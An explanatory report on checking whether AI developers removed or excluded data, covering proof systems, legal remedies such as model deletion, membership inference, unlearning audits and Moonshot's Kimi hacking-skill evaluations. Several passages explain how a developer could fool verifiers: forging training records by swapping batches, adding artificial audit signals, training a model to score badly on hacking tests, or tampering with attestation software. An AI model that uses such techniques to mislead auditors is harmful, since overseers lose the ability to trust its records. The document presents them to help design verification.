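Some proof systems also require a trusted setup, in which somebody generates secret random numbers, uses them to create the system's public settings, and then destroys them. Anyone who kept the numbers could forge proofs, so the developer must not run the setup alone. ZkAudit can use settings that more than 75 participants created together, which are safe as long as at least one participant was honest. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose a proof system that needs no trusted setup, but the one that Wang and colleagues used for *zkUnlearner* does need one.

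A verifier who relies on an attestation trusts the chip's maker to design the processor well and guard its signing keys, and trusts whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it. Anyone who extracts a key from a chip can sign a false statement about any training run, and the signature will look genuine.

Both methods also require someone to check the training program, because they show only that a certain program ran on certain data. The program might, for example, load its starting weights from a model that the developer had already trained on the publisher's articles. ZkAudit requires the starting weights to be random or to come from a public model, but a public model may also have been trained on the articles, so the publisher should insist on random weights.

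*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* recommends combining a secure processor with a zero-knowledge proof. The processor would attest that nobody had altered the software that selects the data. The proof would cover the calculations, so a developer that broke into the processor still could not fake them.

The publisher also needs to know that the model customers use is the same one covered by the proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues rely on separate proofs for this, which show that a committed model produced a given answer. Xia and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That is too slow to do for every answer, but the publisher could pick a few answers at random after receiving them and have the developer prove only those.

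## The case against relying on deletion after training

Suppose the developer has flawless proof that it retrained its model without the publisher's 10,000 articles. The new model may still know most of what the articles reported, because other newspapers covered the same events. The retraining may have cost $50 million, and if the developer had published the old model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can still use them. Sceptics of deletion point to problems like these. Most do not reject deletion outright, but they think courts and regulators expect too much of it. They would focus more on what developers train on in the first place and how people use the finished models.

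### What a deletion request can reach

Bogen and colleagues base their case on the difference between documents and what they call latent information. A developer can remove a document from a dataset before training, but latent information consists of patterns that a model learns from many documents, so there is no single item to remove.

Facts are the simplest example. If one of the publisher's articles revealed that a mayor had hidden a contract, hundreds of other pages may have repeated the news within a day. Retraining without the article leaves those pages in the training data. This may not matter to a copyright owner, since copyright covers an article's wording, not its facts, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants a private fact about themselves forgotten.

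A model can also infer facts that were not in its training data. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer that removes a person's records and then retrains its model. The retrained model still learns patterns from the records of similar people. When a user types in the person's address and a few other public details, the model combines these with the patterns and reveals something about the person's health. The person loses their privacy even though the developer fully honoured the deletion request.

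Dangerous knowledge raises the same difficulty. A high school chemistry course is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, so a developer that wanted to eliminate this ability might have to remove all of school chemistry. Removing that much could also change a model's answers on subjects that seem unrelated. And if a user pastes a deleted article into the prompt, the model can discuss it much as if it had trained on it.

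These examples are strong evidence against deletion as a way to control a model's answers, but much weaker evidence against it as a way to stop a developer from using data without permission. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that if the complaint is that a person never consented, retraining without that person's data may be enough, even if the model can still draw conclusions about them from data that other people agreed to share.

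The publisher should therefore decide what it wants before it asks for evidence. If it objects to unlicensed use, a verifier only has to check what the developer trained on. But if it wants the model to stop answering questions that people used to answer by reading its journalism, proof about the training data won't help.

### Wrongful collection and harmful use

Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, argues that the term "algorithmic disgorgement" now covers two different remedies. If a company collected data wrongfully, a regulator orders deletion so that the company cannot keep the gains. In cases of harmful use, the regulator wants a dangerous product off the market, even if the company built it lawfully. Margot Kaminski summarizes the argument in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

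The FTC's early deletion orders, such as the one against Cambridge Analytica, concerned wrongfully collected data. Lee sees a shift in the case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain the FTC accused of unfairly using facial recognition software. Rite Aid had to tell any third parties that had received its data to delete the models they had trained on it.

Lee compares deletion for harmful use to a product recall. A regulator can order a recall if a product has a pattern of hazardous defects, even without showing that the manufacturer did anything wrong. The manufacturer may only have to add a warning label or make a small repair, but in serious cases it must stop production and refund its customers. The European Union's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of an AI system.

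The reason for an order against a model affects what a verifier has to prove. After a recall of facial recognition software, an inspector can check whether shops still use it and whether it still misidentifies people, without knowing which photographs the developer trained it on. If the order is based on wrongful collection, the inspector faces all the difficulties of checking datasets and training records and finding hidden copies.

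Lee's main practical objection is that several companies usually contribute to an AI system. One gathers the data, another trains a general model, and others adapt it for their own products. If a court ordered the general model deleted because the company that gathered the data had broken the law, that company might lose little, while a firm that had built medical software on the model could lose its product. Lee accepts that deletion may still be right if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great.

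### When deleting a model is disproportionate

Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under the FTC's orders, a company must delete a model even if only a little of its training data was unlawful and almost all of the model's value comes from the rest. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, an early version of the argument, Wilf-Townsend (2024) says, for example, that deletion would probably be disproportionate in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

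Supporters answer, as Rebecca Kelly Slaughter did when she was an FTC commissioner, that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit" from it or from any algorithm they develop with it (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). Wilf-Townsend replies that this principle justifies taking away only the profit that came from the illegal data, which for a large language model may be a tiny part of the total profit.

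He proposes that courts first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if little of it does, a court could order deletion after considering how culpable the developer was, how much hardship each side would suffer, and whether a lesser remedy such as fine-tuning, unlearning or filtering would be enough. For the publisher, these lesser remedies would usually support only the weaker claims of removal.

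The publisher's case shows why this test is appealing and why it is hard to apply. Its articles make up 0.001% of the documents in the corpus. If every document contributed equally to a model worth $1 billion, the articles would account for $10,000, or one dollar each. Destroying the model over $10,000 looks absurd. But edited journalism is probably worth more to a developer than the average web page, and the most direct way to measure how much more would be to train a second model without the articles. Kaminski similarly objects in Jotwell that Wilf-Townsend's test would bring back arguments about the price of the harm, which deletion has the advantage of avoiding.

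The test could also favour the developers that took the most data. If 100,000 publishers each had 10,000 articles in a corpus of a billion documents, a court could find each publisher's share too small to justify deletion, even though together they had supplied the entire corpus. Wilf-Townsend's question about culpability would help here, as would group lawsuits by publishers.

### Leaving data out before training

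A developer that never trains on the data doesn't need to retrain later to remove it. Excluding data may also be more durable than unlearning it. Bogen and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used unlearning to reduce a model's ability to answer dangerous questions about biology, then restored that ability by training the model further on unrelated, harmless material.

Excluding data before training matters most for models with published weights. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a developer cannot recall such a model once people have downloaded it. Deleting the developer's own copy would not affect the downloaded ones.

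Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced in October 2026 that anyone would be able to download the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. It wanted to avoid making the world's most capable hacking model freely available. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training corpus and its reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding material.

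*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect of removing the data. The company gave the model the source code and a working copy of programs such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. In each task, the model had three attempts to exploit the flaw to run arbitrary code. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that Moonshot trained without removing the data.

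Such comparisons are rare because they require a developer to train two versions of a model. The effect was modest, though. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Without the exclusion, the new model would have solved 57.2 percentage points more than that. The exclusion reduced this gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Someone who downloads the released model still gets a very capable hacking tool.

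### What the lower score can establish

One would expect a drop from 90.5% to 81% if Moonshot removed the data. But the score measures a skill, which a developer can weaken in several ways. The same drop might occur if Moonshot removed only half of the data, or kept all of it and trained the model to do badly on hacking tasks.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of the model's hacking skills by British and American government institutes, using a set of exploit-writing tasks called ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The news site The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, might explain the gap. It also reported that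 Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without objecting, so refusals do not explain the low score. The institutes could measure how well the model performed, but they could not determine from the result what Moonshot had trained it on.

The remaining high score does not prove that Moonshot lied, either. A model that understands operating systems and writes excellent code may be able to work out an attack without having read about one. Some skill may also come from earlier training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so its training started from Kimi K3's parameters. Removing data from the later stages would not have removed whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking.

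A verifier would learn more by repeating Moonshot's comparison, but would need the unreleased version to do so. The verifier would also need both datasets to check that they differed only in the hacking material.

### Why exclusion does not replace deletion

Defenders of deletion point out that people often discover misuse only after training. OkCupid's users, for instance, learned of the transfer to Clarifai about five years after it happened, too late to opt out. People may also agree to the use of their data and later change their minds. A rule that covered only future training would not help these people, and it would reward developers for training before anyone could object.

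Outsiders would also need to check that a developer excluded data before training. They could use the same commitments, training records and proofs as for retraining after a deletion request. Tests of the finished model cannot fully replace these, as the Kimi case illustrates.

A promise to exclude data before training may still be easier to believe than a promise to delete it afterward, because the developer usually gains less by breaking it. Lying about deletion saves the developer the whole cost of retraining, while lying about exclusion gains it only the value of the publisher's articles, so a much smaller penalty would deter it. This advantage shrinks when the data is valuable. For example, a developer under pressure to produce the best coding model might be reluctant to give up security-related examples.

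Defenders add that a right to deletion is worth little if nobody can check whether a developer has complied. They argue that because deletion is hard to verify, developers should be required to keep better records. If courts instead stopped ordering deletion, developers would have less reason to keep those records.

### Payment, licences and limits on use

Payment is the easiest alternative to verify, because the publisher can see whether the money has arrived. The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic comes to about $3,100 per work. The judge had earlier found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was infringement, according to the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian legal blog. Paying the authors and destroying the files fitted that finding fairly well, though according to the blog, destroying the files does not address what a model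 has already learned from them.

But payment does not help someone who wants their medical records kept private. It has also been harder for the FTC to obtain since 2021, when the US Supreme Court ruled that one of the FTC's main legal powers does not allow it to make companies hand over their profits. The FTC used deletion more often after that, and Kaminski suggests in Jotwell that some commissioners may have been trying to replace the power they had lost.

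Under a licence, the publisher would agree in advance to let the developer use its articles, for a fee and on conditions. It could then object to a particular use, such as reproducing whole articles, without asking for a new model. The publisher would still need evidence about the training data if it refused to sell a licence, or if the licence covered only some of its archive. The public trust that Chan and colleagues propose would have to inspect training records for the same reason.

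Limits on use restrict what people can do with a model but leave the data in it. Bogen and colleagues mention acceptable use policies and licences that forbid certain applications. Limiting what users see also has a precedent. Under a 2019 ruling by the European Union's highest court on requests to remove links from search results, Google had to hide the links in its versions for EU member states but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its own storage. Limits like these are harder to enforce when a model's weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave out any filter on its output.

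Bogen and colleagues also want regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and not to punish it heavily just because a model still produces something close to the removed data. In the publisher's case, reasonable efforts might mean searching for near-duplicates of the articles, retraining at the next scheduled opportunity and filtering the model's answers until then. The developer would need to record each step, because otherwise it could offer a judge little evidence beyond its own word.

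## Can a test show that data is absent?

Suppose the developer says it has retrained without the publisher's articles and lets the publisher test the new model. The publisher's expert runs membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data, and finds nothing. The developer calls this proof of removal, but recent research mostly supports the publisher's objection that the test was too weak to find anything. Finding nothing can still be substantial evidence if the expert tests many articles and has the right models for comparison.

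### What a clean result is worth

For example, a publisher might have a test that detects 20% of the articles a developer used, with a false positive rate of 1%. Before testing an article, the publisher thinks the developer is equally likely to have kept it or removed it. In 1,000 such cases, the developer would have kept 500 articles, of which the test would flag 100, and removed the other 500, of which the test would flag five.

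The developer kept the article in 100 of the 105 flagged cases, so a positive result raises the probability that the developer kept it from 50% to 95%. The developer also kept the article in 400 of the 895 unflagged cases, so a negative result lowers that probability only from 50% to about 45%.

For a negative result to lower the probability that an article was used from 50% to 5%, a test with a 1% false positive rate would have to detect about 95% of used articles. Current tests detect far fewer of the texts that a language model saw only once. Banaei and colleagues detected 3.8% of such texts at that false positive rate, even with an almost ideal reference model. A negative result from their test would lower the probability only from 50% to 49.3%.

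A negative result is stronger evidence for a collection of articles than for a single one. If the developer kept all 100 articles in a collection, the 20% test should flag about 20 of them, compared with about one if it removed them all. If the test's errors on different articles are independent, the chance of three or fewer flags when all 100 were kept is less than one in a million.

This works only against a developer that kept everything. If the developer removed 9,900 of the publisher's 10,000 articles and missed 100, the test should produce about 119 flags, compared with 100 after complete removal. Even after complete removal, chance would produce at least 119 flags about one time in 30. A clean result for the whole archive can therefore make it very unlikely that the developer kept all the articles, but it is only weak evidence that the developer didn't miss a small number of them.

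### The missing comparison model

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership inference cannot show even that a model was trained on particular data, because nobody can establish that the test's false positive rate is 1%. To measure that rate, a verifier would have to train many models on the developer's other data, without the disputed article, and count how often the test still flagged the article. Outsiders don't know what the other data is or exactly how the developer trained its models, and they could not afford to train that many models even if they did.

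To estimate the test's false positive rate, verifiers usually run it on other texts that the developer cannot have used and count how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. In it, half of all models would, by chance in training, predict an article unusually well without having seen it, but no model would do so for the comparison texts. The verifier would measure a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for this article is 50%. With only one finished model to examine, the verifier could not discover the mistake.

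The comparison texts may also differ from the disputed ones, which explains many of the impressive results in older research. The WikiMIA benchmark compared Wikipedia articles written before 2017, which the models had probably seen, with articles written after the start of 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers tried to tell the two groups apart with a program that looked only at the words in each article, without access to any language model. The program detected 94.7% of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best membership test on that benchmark.

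A publisher could use its own unpublished drafts for comparison, since they match its published articles in date and style. Zhang and colleagues object that other sites quote and discuss published articles, so a model can learn to predict a published article better than a draft without training on the article itself.

Training on similar texts has a comparable effect. When Banaei and colleagues added scientific papers from arXiv to a model's training data, the model's predictions also improved for arXiv papers they had not added. This general improvement was almost twice as large as the extra improvement from adding a particular paper. In more than 99.9% of trials, a verifier who compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, would have wrongly accused the developer of training on those papers. Testing more papers would not correct the error,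 because they all benefit in the same way.

Random markers avoid Zhang and colleagues' objection because the publisher's random draw sets the false positive rate, whatever other data the developer used. This protects an honest developer from a false accusation, but the publisher could still wrongly clear a dishonest one. To support a claim of absence, the verifier needs to know how often a model that still depended on the articles would pass, which is another reason to test the old model first.

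### Membership inference on language models

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen used text higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has 1.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to find out how well membership inference can work. They used an attack called LiRA, which compares the model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, each on a random half of a large collection of web pages.

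Even with 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained for one pass over an amount of data typical for its size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Bigger models were not consistently easier to test, with an AUC of 0.699 at 85 million parameters and 0.553 at one billion.

Repeated training made texts easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC of membership inference rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between the texts that membership inference could identify and those that could be extracted word for word. If one test finds no sign of a publisher's articles, the publisher therefore still has reason to run the other.

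Most verifiers will have no reference models. If one retraining costs $50 million, as in the publisher's example, 128 would cost $6.4 billion. Wang, Wang and colleagues used the open Pythia models to test six common attacks that do not need reference models. They took a copy of a model saved midway through training and compared texts it had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled order. The two groups differed only by chance, and programs given only the texts could not tell the groups apart.

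The six attacks could not reliably do so either. Across five model sizes, they detected between 0.6% and 2.5% of used texts at a false positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would detect 1%. The 2.5% was on the smallest model, and the attack that achieved it did no better than the others on the largest.

| Study | Parameters | Comparison models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | 10 million to 1 billion | 128 reference models | 0.547 to 0.699 |
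| Wang and colleagues, *CheckMIABench* | 70 million to 2.8 billion | None | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | None | 0.517 to 0.566 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | An earlier saved state | 0.603 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | Same data in a different order | 0.745 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | Same data and order, without the added texts | 0.767 |

Banaei and colleagues show most directly why failing to detect data is weak evidence that it is absent. The added documents had measurably changed the model, yet the tests without a reference model scored close to chance.

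Some kinds of text are much easier to detect than others. With the almost ideal reference model and a separate threshold for each kind of text, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of the StackExchange posts that the model had seen once, but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. About 89% of the average effect remained after further training to turn the model into a chatbot.

All of these models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, and results on the larger models could be better or worse. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that repeated runs of LiRA, a strong attack, flagged noticeably different sets of items at the strictest thresholds. It recommends using LiRA to rank items by risk and warns against relying on one run to pick out a few individual items.

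### An honest retraining that fails the test

Many studies of unlearning treat an AUC near 0.5 as success, on the reasoning that the test can no longer distinguish the removed texts from texts the model never saw. Gulati and Wunder tested this reasoning in *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), using models they knew had not trained on the texts in question.

Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 texts at a time. They then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of the texts, which is exact unlearning as far as the fine-tuning is concerned. A fair test should give these retrained models a score near 0.5, and they decided in advance to accept scores from 0.45 to 0.55. In their set-up, a score near 0 is as bad as one near 1, since either means the test can separate the two groups.

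Both retrained models passed on a set of scientific abstracts, with scores of about 0.47. On a set of book excerpts, they scored 0.122 and 0.257, so a verifier relying on this test would have wrongly accused a developer that had done what the publisher asked.

The comparison texts caused the problem, at least for Qwen. The removed excerpts came from one group of books and the comparison excerpts from another, and the fine-tuning had included 800 other excerpts from the first group. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison excerpts with unused ones from the first group, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem, and for only one of the two models.

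The opposite error also occurred. One approximate method trains the model to do worse on the unwanted texts while continuing to train it normally on the rest. On the abstracts, four of the seven strengths tested brought the average score into the accepted range, but they also multiplied the model's perplexity on the texts it was supposed to keep by between 13 and 49 million. The model had largely stopped working, so every text registered as unfamiliar, not just the 200 abstracts it was meant to forget.

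Gulati and Wunder therefore require a model to pass three checks at once:

- The membership score must be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The model's loss on the removed texts must rise by at least half as much as it does after retraining, while its average loss on the kept texts moves by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity on kept and unseen texts must not rise by more than 10%.

The retrained Llama models passed the test on the abstracts, the only combination of model and dataset that received a full verdict. Three approximate methods did not pass at any of the settings tried. The experiments covered only small models and one style of fine-tuning, so they do not show that these methods always fail.

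A verifier also has to allow for changes unrelated to deletion. When Gulati and Wunder trained the models on 200 new texts without deleting anything, the loss on the disputed texts moved 6% to 13% of the way towards the retrained result. A developer that updates its model every month would therefore produce some apparent forgetting even if it deleted nothing.

Google Research also considers it a mistake to simply compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, and instead used a relative test on three samples. Such a test measures which of two samples a third resembles more closely, so it does not require an exact match, which even two training runs conducted honestly might not produce.

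### Comparing the model before and after deletion

A verifier who can query both the old and new models can run a much better test. For each article, the verifier measures how much worse the new model predicts the text than the old one did. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, this change in loss separated the removed texts from the kept ones almost perfectly after retraining, with an AUC above 0.99.

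That result probably overstates how well the method would work for the publisher. Their models were fine-tuned on each text six times, whereas the developer's model was trained on each of the publisher's articles once, among a billion documents. The test's flags are also often wrong when removed texts are rare. Gulati and Wunder estimate that if one text in 101 had been removed, only 37% to 79% of the texts flagged by the best detectors would actually have been removed. This is less of a problem for the publisher because it already knows which articles to check.

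*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes that developers make this comparison easier. It found that none of eleven existing methods did well on all four of forgetting, general performance, privacy and auditability. Its own method adds a training objective that widens the gap between removed and kept texts for an auditor, and hides the gap from ordinary users. But a signal added deliberately is weaker evidence than one that arises naturally. It shows that the developer treated the listed texts differently, which a developer could do without removing their influence.

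The comparison also creates a privacy risk, because someone who obtains both models can use it to find out what other people asked the developer to remove. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* found that unlearning can make such texts easier to identify than if the developer had not changed the model.

In *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) prove that some loss of privacy is unavoidable when auditing convex models, a simple class in which training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. An auditor who can only query such a model cannot identify insufficient unlearning without also learning something about whose data was in the training set. This hardly matters for a newspaper, whose articles are already public, but a hospital patient might reasonably refuse a test that could reveal whether their records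 were used.

### Measuring how far unlearning falls short

Some approximate methods come with a mathematical guarantee, expressed by a number called epsilon (ε). A method satisfies the guarantee if, for every set *S* of models that unlearning or retraining could produce,

Pr[unlearned model is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[retrained model is in *S*]

and the same is true with the two models swapped. The general definition also allows a small additional error.

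If ε is 0, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than 1.11 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining without the data, or vice versa. That ratio can reach 2.7 if ε is 1. If ε is 10, it can reach 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) calculates a lower bound on ε from experiments structured as a guessing game.

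1. The auditor sets aside a pool of data, divides it into batches and picks half of the batches at random.
2. The auditor trains a model on the picked batches and the rest of the training data, then has the method unlearn the picked batches.
3. Looking only at the answers of the resulting model, the auditor guesses which batches it unlearned and which it never saw. The auditor can skip uncertain ones.
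4. The auditor repeats this with new random picks and counts the correct guesses.

After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be no more accurate than chance. If they are reliably more accurate, the auditor can calculate a minimum value for ε with 95% confidence.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and on a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. The figures for photographs come from tests in which the removed pictures were chosen at random.

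| Method | Guarantee | Minimum ε, photographs | Minimum ε, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment using second derivatives | For convex models only | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the kept data | None | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Training to do worse on the removed data | None | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Model clipping, which limits the parameters and adds noise | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |

An ε of 142.5 means that some outcome is about 10⁶² times more likely after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse. The method that produced this result has a proven guarantee, but the proof assumes a convex model, and neural networks are not convex. A developer could quote the guarantee in good faith without noticing that it does not apply. The audit is very good at exposing this kind of mistake.

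Auditing is much less good at confirming success. Model clipping scored about 0 even at settings that guaranteed only an ε of 100,000, which is no protection in practice. Either the method works far better than its guarantee requires or the auditor is too weak to detect the failure. To investigate, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited simple convex problems that they could analyse exactly. In one of them, their best audit found a minimum ε of 0.39 where the guarantee was 1, and about 11 where it was 100. These gaps were smaller than for neural networks but still large.

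The audit also examines a method, not a particular company's model, so a developer could announce a well-audited method and then not run it. The auditor has to train and unlearn dozens or hundreds of times, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a model that costs $50 million to train. The very different scores for photographs and Shakespeare suggest that results from a small experiment may not carry over.

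Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, wanted an audit that needs neither a retrained model nor many reference models. They based it on "proof of ignorance", the idea that a model should be able to demonstrate that it does not know something, and applied it to ten unlearning methods on six datasets. Like Sarmasarkar and colleagues, they found that methods based on second derivatives failed even when they came with a formal certificate. Methods that push the model to do worse on the removed data damaged the model without making it forget that data.

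The two groups disagree about whether further training on the kept data works. Ye and colleagues found that methods based on fine-tuning can unlearn effectively, while Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured a minimum ε above 80 for one such method on photographs. The difference may come from the details of the methods or what each audit counts as forgetting. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same model passed one criterion for unlearning and failed another. A developer that chooses its own test can therefore probably find one it passes, so the publisher should insist on agreeing on the test before the developer starts work.

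### Knowledge that comes back

Supposedly unlearned knowledge sometimes returns after a little more training. If the new training material is unrelated to that knowledge, as in the biology case that Bogen and colleagues describe, the material could not have taught it to the model, so the knowledge must still have been in the parameters. Rapid relearning from the original material is weaker evidence, because any model learns something from that material. The verifier then needs to compare the model with one that never had the knowledge.

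A verifier with the model's weights could adapt this idea to the publisher's archive. The verifier would briefly train a copy of the model on half of the 10,000 articles, then check whether it had become better at predicting the other half. The model would inevitably improve somewhat by picking up the newspaper's style. The verifier would therefore have to compare this improvement with the improvement on unpublished articles of the same kind, which brings back the problem of finding a fair comparison.

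More persistent testing sometimes recovers knowledge that ordinary testing misses. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) compares how much unlearned language models revealed in ordinary testing and under several auditing techniques. On RWKU, a benchmark about real-world knowledge, the auditing techniques recovered noticeably more, and the method that had looked best in ordinary testing did significantly worse under them. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, the techniques made hardly any difference. The publisher's articles are about real events, so its expert should not be much reassured by a good score on invented ones.

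If the knowledge comes back, that is strong evidence against the developer's claim that the model no longer depends on the articles. If it does not, the verifier has shown only that the techniques they tried did not recover it.

### Checking internal representations

A model's outputs can suggest that it has unlearned data even when the model itself is unchanged, so Zhou and colleagues propose checking what happens inside the model. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. The verifier runs the old and new models on the same pictures and compares their representations in four ways.

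- Which parts of the layer respond most strongly to the picture?
- How far has the representation moved?
- Does the picture still have the same nearest neighbours, meaning the pictures with the most similar representations?
- Does it still sit close to other pictures of the same category, by the new model's own standards?

The neighbour check compares a picture's nearest neighbours in two models. Suppose the picture has ten nearest neighbours in each model, and four of them are the same. There are 16 distinct neighbours in total, so the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25, and the score for change is 0.75.

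Any update to a model changes some of its representations. To allow for this, the verifier makes the same measurements on an equal number of pictures that the developer was supposed to keep, and looks for changes concentrated on the removed pictures. The verifier then repeatedly shuffles the labels "removed" and "kept" to see how large a difference arises by chance. The new model passes only if at least two of the four measures clearly indicate unlearning.

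Zhou and colleagues tested the check on three image datasets with six unlearning methods, including full retraining. The check accepted 98.9% of models that had unlearned a whole category, such as every photograph of one person, and 94.9% of models that had unlearned individual pictures. It rejected more than 99% of models with faked outputs. When they trained a model further on the pictures it was supposed to forget, which changes the representations without removing anything, the check rejected it at least 92% of the time.

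These were small image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to future work. The verifier also needs the original model, which a developer may have deleted or may not want to share. The verifier does not have to see the parameters, but the software that reads out the representations must report them accurately, and the check does not cover a developer that tampers with that software.

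The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues counted accepting a model as correct if the developer had used any of the six methods, four of which are approximate. One of these, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the kept data and differ from it on the removed data. The check accepted about 99% of the models that had unlearned a category with SCRUB. None of the SCRUB settings that Gulati and Wunder tried on a language model passed their three checks. The experiments are too different to compare directly, but passing the representation check evidently shows that the developer did something substantial about the data it was asked to remove, not that the data has no remaining influence.

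The check is weaker still if the developer removed only part of the data. Zhou and colleagues retrained some models after removing only some of the pictures in the request. When they removed a quarter of them, the check almost always detected that the removal was incomplete. When they removed three quarters, it passed 84% of the models in the category tests and 65% in the tests with individual pictures, although the remaining quarter was still in the training data.

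## Can a developer fake the training record?

A developer that wants to avoid retraining could keep its model and rewrite the training record. Wherever one of the publisher's articles appears in a batch, the new record would list another document that changes the parameters by almost the same amount. A verifier who repeated that training step would get very close to the next saved state and might conclude that the developer had never used the article. Researchers call this data forging. A developer could also use a forged record to dispute a positive membership test.

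In 2021 Thudi and colleagues argued that a training record cannot by itself prove that a developer left data out, because the developer could forge it. Later experiments suggest that most forgeries are easy to detect. The main exception is swapping a single document in a large batch, which is mostly what a developer would need to do to hide the publisher's articles.

### Different batches with the same average

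In each training step, the developer computes a gradient for every document in the batch. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the model's error on that document fastest. The developer then moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the average gradient:

new parameters = old parameters − *η* × (1/*n*) × [*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ]

Here *n* is the number of documents in the batch, *g*ᵢ is the gradient for document *i*, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

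The documents in a batch affect a training step only through the average of their gradients. Suppose a model has one parameter and each batch has two documents. A pair with gradients of 2 and 6 averages 4, and so does a pair with gradients of 3 and 5. If the developer trained on the first pair, which includes the publisher's article, it can record the second pair instead. Both pairs give the parameter the same value, so nobody can tell from that value which pair the developer used.

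In a real model, the averages would have to match for billions of parameters. Thudi and colleagues argue that large batches make a close match likely, because the average over many random documents tends to be near the average over the whole corpus. For a batch of *n* documents, the probability that the two averages differ by more than *ε* is at most *σ*²/(*nε*²), where *σ*² measures how much the gradients of individual documents vary. This probability approaches zero as *n* grows, so two very large batches give nearly the same step even if they share no documents.

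From this they prove that forgeries exist for any tolerance above zero. Almost every dataset can be extended into a larger one that a developer could pass off as a dataset sharing no items with it, provided the developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data.

They conclude that an auditor has to verify the unlearning procedure, because neither a model's parameters nor the whole series of saved states can show that unlearning took place. A developer could change nothing and truthfully say that training without the article might have produced the same parameters. Their conclusion also applies to proof-of-learning. That method was designed to expose model thieves, who don't have the real training history. The developer does, and needs to alter only the steps that used the article. Choi and colleagues note that other researchers have since shown that the first proof-of-learning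 scheme was open to cheating.

Even if the developer could not change old records, it could start a new run and choose its batches to imitate the old one. The verifier would see a genuine training run without the articles, but the run would produce almost the same model as before.

### Finding a forgery among real documents

Thudi and colleagues prove that forgeries exist but acknowledge that they do not know what these forgeries look like, so a developer could not use the proof to find one. Batch averages also converge slowly to the corpus average. If the gradients of single documents typically lie one unit from the corpus average, the averages of batches of 10,000 typically lie 0.01 units from it. To get within a millionth of a unit by averaging alone, the developer would need batches of a trillion documents.

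A developer can do better by searching for a replacement batch. For each step that used the unwanted item, Thudi and colleagues drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one that came closest to the original result. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the parameters after the forged step differed from the originals by about 10⁻⁶. Here and below, the difference is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding parameters.

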